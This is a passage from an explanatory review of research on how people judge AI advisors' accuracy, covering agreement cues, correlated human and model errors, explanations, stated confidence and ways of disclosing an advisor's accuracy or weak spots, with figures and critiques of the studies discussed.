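Users can learn more from agreement by focusing on the questions they feel sure about. Suppose a user is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and guesses on the other half. Agreement on the guesses is no evidence of how accurate an advisor is if its mistakes are independent of the user's. On the other questions, the advisor agrees 74% of the time if it is right 80% of the time, and 58% if it is right 60% of the time. An ideal observer would need about 225 questions to recognise the weaker advisor if it counted every agreement equally, but about 100, including the guesses, if it ignored agreement on the guesses.

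Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments on how people learn from agreement. They used the same kind of dot task as Jaquiery and Yeung and adjusted its difficulty so that each participant was right about 70% of the time. After each judgement, participants got advice from one of several computer-generated advisors, which appeared as people with photographs and voices. Participants could then change their answer or their confidence in it.

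In the first experiment, the advisors' mistakes were independent of the participants'. Advisors that were right 80% of the time influenced the 46 participants more than advisors that were right 60% of the time. The researchers found no reliable difference between participants who got feedback and those who didn't, although with 23 people in each group they could easily have missed one.

The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, because it shared one in six of their mistakes. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, because it shared five in six. Of two more advisors, one was high on both measures and the other was low on both. Without feedback, participants rated the advisors that agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy made no detectable difference.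 With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but when two advisors were equally accurate, participants still preferred the one that agreed with them more often.

When participants without feedback used the advice, the more accurate advisors did shift their confidence somewhat more, though agreement had a larger effect. Accuracy may have mattered because people tend to feel surer when they are right, so they trust an advisor more for agreeing with their right answers than for agreeing with their mistakes.

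But people's confidence in their own answers can also lead them to the wrong advisor. In the third experiment, three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. They differed in how often they agreed with participants' right answers when participants felt sure and when they felt unsure. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the advisor that backed them when they already felt sure, although its lead over one of the others could have been due to chance. With feedback, they rated this advisor lowest and preferred the one that backed them when they felt unsure. This preference makes sense because people gain little from being told they are right about something they already know.

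### A model that makes most people's mistakes

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge a machine learning model by whether it agrees with them, too. Jones and colleagues had removed this cue from their chatbot experiments. Lu and Yin's participants read about a speed date and predicted whether one dater would want to see the other again. They then saw a simulated model's prediction and gave a final answer.

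People tend to feel sure of their answers to the first 20 questions. In a pilot study, the most popular answer was right on 14 of them and wrong on six. In the first experiment, 301 participants each worked with one of three models, all of which were right on 14 of the 20. One model always gave the most popular answer, so it made the same six mistakes that most people make. Another was right on those six but wrong on six that most people get right. Participants agreed with the first model 90% of the time and with the second 45%. Agreement with the third model was in between.

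Participants got no feedback. On the first 20 questions, someone who gave the most popular answers would have made six mistakes. The least agreeable model got all six of those questions right, while the most agreeable model got none of them right. All three models then gave identical predictions on ten further questions, which people tend to find harder. When participants' first answers to these differed from the model's, those who had worked with the most agreeable model switched to its prediction more often than those who had worked with the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate.

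A second experiment suggests that telling people how accurate a model has been can remove this effect. After the first 20 questions, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants that their model had answered either 50% or 80% of those questions correctly. Participants then relied more on the more accurate models, and how often a model had agreed with them no longer made a clear difference overall. If anything, participants with an 80% accurate model relied on it slightly more when it had often disagreed with them.

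Users who know an advisor's accuracy can sometimes infer something about their own from how often they disagree with it. Suppose a user disagrees with an 80% accurate model on half of a set of two-choice questions. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree. The model is wrong on only 20% of the questions, so the user must be wrong on at least 30%. A user who disagreed with the same model on only 20% of the questions could not conclude that they had made any mistakes, since the model might have been wrong every time they disagreed.

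In Lu and Yin's third experiment, confidence had a less simple effect than the dot experiments suggest. Disagreeing with the model on questions people felt sure about reduced their reliance on it only if they had also felt sure about most of the questions on which they agreed with it. This result is less secure because the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

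### When one of two AIs confirms a mistake

People can also ignore one advisor because another agrees with them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI systems to play alongside them. The 16 systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer.

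The teams mostly used this help well. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. They failed to adopt a right answer from an AI in only 3.9% of the cases where they could have, and gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7%. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team rejected correct help 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answer more than 10% of the time. Teams rejected correct help at most 56 times (3.9% of all 1,440 decisions), so the 64.5% figure must come from fewer than a hundred cases.

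Gor and colleagues attribute the rejected help to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But a team that only counted votes would also have rejected it, because two of the three answers matched. Teams also revised their answers most often because the AIs agreed (55% of revisions). When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched 82% of the time, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed.

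Counting votes works well if advisors rarely make the same mistake. Suppose the team and the two AIs are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over ten possible wrong answers. If two of them give the same answer and the third gives another, the shared answer is right about 90% of the time. But if each question has one tempting wrong answer that everyone who errs will choose, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time, no more often than the answer of any one of them alone.

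### How independent is a second opinion?

A user who doubts an advisor can ask someone else, but other people often make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, analysed thousands of people's judgements about small images, emotions in video clips and world events. Three people judging the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their mistakes had been independent. For emotions and forecasts of world events, the ratio was 2.7.

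People probably make the same mistakes mainly because some cases are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose each person misjudges 5% of images, and all of these mistakes fall on the same tenth of the images, where each person has an even chance of being wrong. Three people will then all be wrong on 1.25% of the images, which is 100 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. The ratio can be very large when people are usually right, because independent mistakes would then almost never coincide.

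Accurate judges still share mistakes, so asking better judges helps less than one might expect. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Three teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were all wrong 1.21 times as often as three people from different teams, after adjusting for their accuracy and the difficulty of the questions. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no more mistakes than others. The teams may not have formed at random, so something other than seeing each other's forecasts could explain why teammates shared more mistakes.

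People may also seek second opinions from those who share their mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung ran a computer simulation in which people learned whom to trust from how often others agreed with them. When they got no feedback, they came to trust those who shared their bias.

Asking the same AI again is often little better than asking once. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models read the opening of a card game and work out how each player used hints. When there was some evidence about a player, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The models differed much less in how often three separate answers were all wrong, which was 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If each model's mistakes had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

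To express this as a number of independent opinions, the researchers asked how many independent observers with the same error rate would all be wrong equally often. If the error rate is p and all three answers are wrong with probability P, that number is

ln P / ln p

Three answers from GPT-5.4-mini were worth about 1.6 independent ones, and three from Claude Opus 5.5 about 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5, the better model, made fewer mistakes but usually repeated the ones it made. A user who asked it three times and got the same answer would have learned very little from the repetition.

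Asking a different company's model may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, while errors by different human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2, it would reduce the error about as much as averaging 2.1 independent forecasts.

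Models also choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection between them. That pair was extreme, but the errors of more accurate models were generally more similar. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

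Some of this similarity comes from the questions rather than the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the excess correlation between models shrank considerably, and became slightly negative for some pairs, after allowing for some questions being harder than others. The cause makes no difference to someone who gets the same wrong answer from two models, but it matters when choosing a second advisor, because switching models can avoid one model's quirks but not the difficulty of the question. In the card game, four different Claude models were less accurate on average than Claude Opus 5.5, but three of them were all wrong together slightly less often (7.5%) than three copies of Opus (9.0%).

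### When two judgements are no better than one

Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a user and an advisor can be together. If the user always picks one of their two answers, the user will be wrong whenever both answers are wrong, so their joint accuracy can be at most 1 − w. For the 70% accurate user at the start, an 80% accurate advisor with independent mistakes allows a maximum of 94%. If the user is also wrong on every question the advisor gets wrong, the maximum is 80%, which the user could reach by copying the advisor every time.

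Reaching the maximum would require knowing who is right in every disagreement. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study how much a pair can gain when all they have is their two answers and their confidence in each. They measure overlap by the error correlation, which in the notation above is

ρ = (w − uv) / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v))

The correlation ρ between the user's and the advisor's mistakes is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the two are always wrong together. It is about 0.76 for the advisor that is wrong only where the user is also wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that combining two judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge only if ρ is below a critical value. They reason that judges who share most of their mistakes disagree mainly when both are close to guessing, so their confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

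The result applies to two-choice questions and assumes that confidence follows the equal-spread bell curves of signal detection theory. The simple version of the critical value also assumes that both judges are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance, in which case the value is about 0.5. For more accurate judges, the paper is inconsistent. If both are right 80% of the time, its explanation in words gives a critical value of 0.8, while its formula gives 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

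There is also reason to doubt that the benefit stops at a sharp threshold. In standard signal detection theory, two equally good judges who add up their evidence have a joint sensitivity of

d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between their impressions on questions with the same right answer. This is always higher than either judge's own d′ unless r is exactly 1. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time would together be right 88% of the time if r were 0, 83% if it were 0.5 and 80.3% if it were 0.95. Combining similar judgements would therefore still help, but too little for most people to notice.

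The paper's data are compatible with either view. Guo and colleagues paired people with AI models that had classified the same images, then combined the judgements within each of the 4,000 pairs. Pairs below the critical correlation were 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. The limit also doesn't apply when people use advice to think of a new answer. In the quiz tournaments, teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first.

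Guo and colleagues suggest that most pairs of people and AIs share too many mistakes to benefit from working together. But in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people's errors were only weakly correlated with the AI's (about 0.15). The person's first answer and the AI's were both wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with about 7% if their mistakes had been independent. People could therefore have gained a lot from the advice, but they rejected most of the correct answers that differed from their own. The overlap in mistakes may grow with use, since people who worked with a biased AI on tasks involving dots, faces and tissue samples took on some of its mistakes.

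## Do explanations and stated confidence expose mistakes or hide them?

Explanations mostly make people more willing to accept an AI advisor's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. Stated confidence can expose mistakes if it is lower when the advisor is wrong, but users seldom know whether this is true unless they get feedback.

Explanations and stated confidence help people catch mistakes only if they differ between right and wrong advice and people can see the difference. Suppose the insurance clerk's advisor is wrong on 10% of claims, and adds "I'm not certain" to 60% of its wrong answers and 6% of its right ones. An answer with those words has about a 53% chance of being wrong, so the clerk should check it. If the advisor adds them to 60% of its right answers too, that chance is only 10%, the same as for any other answer, and the words don't help the clerk decide which answers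 to check.

A cue that makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, increases their reliance on the advisor but doesn't change their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It can still make them more accurate. Suppose an advisor is right 75% of the time on two-choice questions, and a cue raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points. In every 100 decisions, an average of 7.5 change from wrong to right and 2.5 change from right to wrong, a net gain of five correct decisions.

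### Explanations that persuade either way

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), by some of the researchers behind the assembly-line game, tested explanations from an older language model. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, and got feedback after every answer. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, roughly as often as people working alone.

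Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly without an explanation and 88% with one. Explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

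The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw an explanation were about five points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that most people could judge correctly, and the researchers suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less.

Explanations may also have added little because the confidence scores already showed where the AI was more likely to be wrong. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews it was least confident about, so it was wrong on 28% of those and 4% of the rest. Some participants therefore also saw the case for the opposite answer whenever confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but they were not clearly more accurate overall. Even on those reviews, the AI was right 72% of the time,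 and anyone who doubted it still had to judge the review correctly.

Explanations from a newer model had a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 and no feedback. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

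| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | d′ | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of right final decisions "appropriate reliance". This share rose by five percentage points between the first group and the last, but d′ (calculated here from their figures), which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, hardly changed. People with the fuller display mostly just followed the model more. Every group would have done better by following all of the model's advice, which would have made 75% of their decisions right.

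Over the whole experiment, people overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so their doubts had some basis. But because there was three times as much right advice as wrong, they still overrode right advice in more trials (20.8%) than wrong advice (9.7%), so acting on their doubts was not worthwhile overall.

One reason may be that the explanations described how the model reached its answer without telling people anything new about the car. A well-argued case for a wrong answer can also persuade people, as in the chatbot experiments, where conversations changed far more minds than one-line hints did.

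In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), links to outside sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than explanations did. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of its answers were wrong, and nobody got feedback. An explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. (People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) Links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%.

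The links passed the test because they led to mostly accurate information whichever answer Theta gave. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People seem to value such evidence when they can see it easily. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, participants could open the documents behind the AI's verdict without leaving the page, and they named these documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong.

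### When the advisor says how sure it is

An advisor's confidence is well calibrated if it matches the advisor's accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A well-calibrated advisor can still be as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. Suppose the advisor that fails on all foreign claims states 90% confidence on every claim. It is right on 90% of claims, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but the clerk can't use that confidence to choose which claims to check. Another advisor might state 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. It is badly overconfident, but a clerk who learned that 95% meant a wrong answer could catch every mistake.

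Without feedback, most people do not notice when an AI's stated confidence is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 252 people identify the American city in a photograph with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first experiment, participants did ten practice tasks without feedback. In the second, the researchers told them beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave feedback during practice. Everyone then did 30 main tasks without feedback. The table shows how many people correctly said after practice that the confidence was too low or too high, and how much the AI's advice improved their accuracy in the main tasks.

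| Average stated confidence | Noticed the mismatch, without help | Noticed the mismatch, with help | Accuracy gain, without help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Participants saw only ten cases. Even with feedback, an ideal observer would need about 106 to tell 70% accuracy from a claimed 80% at odds of 20 to 1, so the low figures without help do not show that people were inattentive. The high figures with help are unimpressive because the researchers had already told people the answer, and even then about a quarter got it wrong.

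Knowing about the mismatch between the AI's stated confidence and its accuracy did not clearly improve people's results. On the researchers' measures, over-reliance on the overconfident AI fell from 41% to 32%, but under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%. People who learned that the AI overstated its confidence also trusted its predictions less, although it was right as often as the well-calibrated AI. They would have done better to subtract ten points from its stated confidence and otherwise treat its advice as before.

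People can learn to correct for misleading confidence if they get enough feedback and the AI's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that claim. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots, so people could judge the AI only by its confidence. Each person judged whether 50 of these claims were right and got feedback after each one. The AI was right half the time.

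The overconfident version typically stated about 88% confidence when right and 50% when wrong. People judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds, little better than guessing, but 87% of the time in the last ten. By the end, they did about as well with a well-calibrated version (86%) and an underconfident one (88%). With a fourth version, which was more confident when wrong than when right, people's accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them failed to learn how to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, those who failed were mostly ignoring the scores rather than still trusting high confidence.

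Learning to read an AI's confidence would be much harder in ordinary use. Li and Steyvers made the AI's confidence so informative that an ideal observer could judge 97% of its answers correctly, and participants had no task of their own to do. A real advisor's confidence is usually a weaker guide, and people who rarely find out whether the advisor was right have little chance to learn.

Overstating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions when they rely on it too little. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments on tasks such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. When the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, people's accuracy rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The AI was better at these tasks than the people were, but they had been ignoring much of its advice when it reported low confidence.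 The researchers also exaggerated its confidence in wrong answers, which made those answers more persuasive. If the AI had been worse than its users, the same change would probably have made them less accurate.

### What people hear in a language model's answer

Chatbots seldom give a confidence score unless asked, and the score may mean little. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a language model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it stated its confidence in words, and in 80% when it gave a number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may be a learned way of talking rather than a sign of internal uncertainty, and that users may trust a precise number too much.

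An AI's stated confidence influences people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions about a quarter of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was very certain. It made no difference whether they saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither.

Users usually have to guess how sure a model is from the way it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well they do this with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated. Across the experiments, 301 people read the answers and estimated the chance that each was right. They did not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

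For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, this is a sensitivity (d′) of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the people. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it did not reach readers.

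Longer explanations made people trust a model's answers more, whether right or wrong, but did not help them tell which were right. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest answers had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. People picked out the right answer in 54% of comparisons with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

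Plain statements of doubt worked better. The researchers made the models say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" regardless of their internal confidence, then looked only at cases where the words happened to match it. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy. But people's final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the model's.

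A confident tone can also discourage people from looking for flaws. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a pictured situation, along with its reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning and left the rest intact. People reported an error in 69% of the reasoning with a contradiction, 66% with an invented detail, 39% with a missing step and 15.5% with no planted error. These rates give a d′, which measures how well people told flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that models produce on their own.

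Confident wording reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but did not change their trust ratings. The estimate pools cases where the reasoning was sound with cases where it was flawed, so people may have become less willing to report errors, not worse at noticing them. In ordinary use, nobody asks people whether the reasoning contains an error, so they would probably notice fewer errors.

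### When the advisor contradicts itself

A contradiction is a better warning sign than a hesitant tone because two contradictory statements cannot both be true. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

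The contradictions arose by accident and involved only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Most people still agreed with the wrong answer, even though the figures that refuted it were in front of them. A user who relies on contradictions to spot mistakes will miss most of them, since nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent.

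Users can expose some mistakes by asking the same question again, but only if the advisor's errors vary from one answer to the next. Suppose an advisor answers a yes-or-no question and has a 20% chance of being wrong each time, regardless of what it said before. If a user asks twice, the answers will differ 32% of the time, and one of them must then be wrong. If they match, the chance that both are wrong is only about 6%. If the advisor is instead wrong on 20% of questions but always gives the same answer to the same question, its answers will always match, and the chance that they are wrong will still be 20%.

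When scattered mistakes come from chance variation in a model's answers, the model tends to contradict itself. Mistakes that follow a rule usually recur because their cause remains. But mistakes that look scattered to a user can also recur every time on the same questions, so an advisor that answers consistently may have either pattern of mistakes. Better models may also contradict themselves less often per mistake, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Beaumaster and Schrater's card game.

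People nevertheless tend to treat repetition as confirmation. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT changed its answer or contradicted itself, people often questioned it further, and one rejected its answer after noticing the inconsistency. But some became more confident after ChatGPT gave them the same answer several times.

The used-car experiment shows how agreement between an advisor's verdicts can hide its mistakes. One verdict was based on a car's photographs and the other on its technical details, and each came from a separate request to the same model. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of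 wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25%.

Showing people the two verdicts changed almost nothing when the verdicts disagreed. People may have found it natural for photographs and technical details to suggest different prices, whereas an explanation that contradicts itself is plainly wrong somewhere. Ignoring the disagreement did no harm here because the researchers had made it uninformative. But if an advisor's verdicts disagreed more often when it was wrong, people who reacted the same way would be falsely reassured by agreement and would miss the warning that disagreement gave them.

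## What helps people notice?

Most of the measures researchers have tested change how much of an AI advisor's advice people accept, but few make people much better at telling wrong advice from right. Giving people an overall error rate can only change how much advice they accept. Describing the cases where the advisor fails can also help them tell wrong advice from right, if they recognise those cases and can do better on them without the advisor. Feedback can do both, but many users never get any.

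### Disclosing how accurate the advisor is

Disclosing an advisor's accuracy should help most when the advisor is wrong far more often than people expect. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues tested this on lie detection in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024). In their study, 545 Americans each read five transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw the guesses of an AI system that used GPT-4 and could keep their own guess or switch to the AI's.

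The researchers picked the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. They told roughly half of the participants how many it got right, but nobody learned whether any particular guess was right.

| AI's accuracy | Disclosed | Switched to the AI's guess | Right before seeing the AI's guesses | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
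| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 37% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

The worst AI lowered people's accuracy by about five points from their unaided level when they didn't know how bad it was, and did no clear harm when they knew. But the informed group had started about five points lower, probably by chance, so it had fewer right answers to lose, and both groups finished at 25%. The better evidence that disclosure helps is that informed people switched less often to the two weaker AIs' answers, and that those with the 40% accurate AI finished six points ahead of the uninformed group.

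Participants who were not told the AI's accuracy did not notice how bad the worst AI was. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked how many of the AI's five guesses were right, the median answer was three, whether the true number was one, two or three. Extra groups asked before they saw any of the guesses also said three. People seem to have kept their initial expectation, which is understandable because they saw only five cases and got no feedback.

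Even the informed participants adopted the worst AI's guess in 14% of their decisions. They also couldn't make full use of what they knew, because the experiment only let them choose between their own guess and the AI's. If an AI picks one of three contestants and is right only 20% of the time, each of the other two has a 40% chance of being the honest one, other things being equal. Anyone whose own guess matched the AI's should therefore have switched to one of the other two, which the experiment didn't allow.

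The disclosed accuracy figure was exactly right for the five transcripts each person had read. In ordinary use, the figure comes from cases other than the ones the person sees. If an insurance office truthfully tells its clerks that an advisor is 90% accurate, but the advisor fails on every foreign claim, the figure will mislead a clerk who handles mostly foreign claims.

### Describing where the advisor fails

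People who use an AI advisor need to know where its mistakes fall. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether describing an AI's weak spots to people helps. They hired 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third of the people worked alone, a third had a simulated AI, and a third had the AI with descriptions of its weak spots.

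Everyone judged 30 cases. The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary cases. The other ten were split evenly between two error regions, and the AI got only two right in one region and one in the other. For hotel reviews, for example, the regions were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For each case in these regions, people in the third group saw a note on how often the AI was wrong about cases of that kind, so they did not have to remember the regions or recognise the cases themselves.

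The notes on where the AI failed clearly improved people's accuracy in only one of the six error regions, a pair of similar woodpecker species. People with the AI alone did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they trusted its wrong labels. People who also saw the notes did about as well as those with no AI. On the satellite images, people were about 90% accurate on their own, so they could correct the AI without the notes.

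People failed to use the information in the notes when judging the hotel reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answers in both error regions would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. People did worse than the 73% they would have scored by always following the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Participants improved with practice, by about 0.6 percentage points with each review.

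The notes may also have helped by making people more willing to follow the AI on ordinary cases. On ordinary hotel reviews, people with the notes were about seven points more accurate than people with the AI but no notes, though this difference could be due to chance. The overall difference between these two groups could also be due to chance in all three tasks. People with both the AI and the notes did clearly better than people working alone in two of the three tasks, but this comparison doesn't show how much the notes contributed. The notes made no clear difference to how much people said they trusted the AI.

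### Finding the pattern before teaching it

Cabrera and colleagues knew where their AI would fail because they had decided it themselves. With a real advisor, someone first has to find out where it fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigates why an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's failures had not made them more accurate. It tests whether the model's mistakes formed patterns, whether software could find those patterns, and whether people could learn them.

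For any group of questions, they calculated two numbers:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group of cases is worth teaching people about if it has both high coverage (its share of all the advisor's errors) and a high error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones within the group). Suppose the clerk's advisor is wrong about five of ten foreign claims and five of 90 domestic ones. Each group has a coverage of 50%, but the error ratio is 1 for foreign claims and only 0.06 for domestic ones. It would therefore be useful to warn the clerk about foreign claims but not about domestic ones.

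Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of problems with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least a third of the time. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, they found five such groups for GPT-3.5, which covered 38% of its mistakes. For the more accurate GPT-4o, they found one, which covered 11%. A user who learned that pattern would still have no warning of the other 89%. Both models are now old, but the problem could be worse with current ones, since an accurate model may have few kinds of question on which it fails a third of the time. A lower threshold would find more groups, but then most of the answers that users learned to distrust would be right.

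Software found some of the patterns, though often only roughly. The researchers compared its descriptions with the known patterns on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method, giving GPT-4o a list of the mistakes and asking what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The method from the earlier teaching attempt never scored above 3.25. The researchers consider a description that scores 4 detailed enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. They did not measure how many false patterns each method produced, which matters because a user who learned a false pattern would reject good advice.

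Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, took a lesson that described GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Before and after it, they said whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen made better choices after the lesson. The study had no comparison group without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again.

The lesson made people worse at predicting the model's performance on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't really fit. The paper also doesn't separate questions the model got right from those it got wrong, so we can't tell how much people improved at telling the two apart and how much they became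 warier.

The earlier attempt measured whether people answered more questions correctly with the AI's help, and found no improvement. That is a harder test, because someone who correctly expects the AI to fail may still not know the answer.

### Warning people that the advisor can be wrong

A general warning is the easiest measure to introduce because nobody has to find a pattern in the AI's mistakes or know its error rate. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with their made-up disease. The simulated AI labelled 60 tissue samples and got ten wrong, all of one kind near the borderline between healthy and diseased. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

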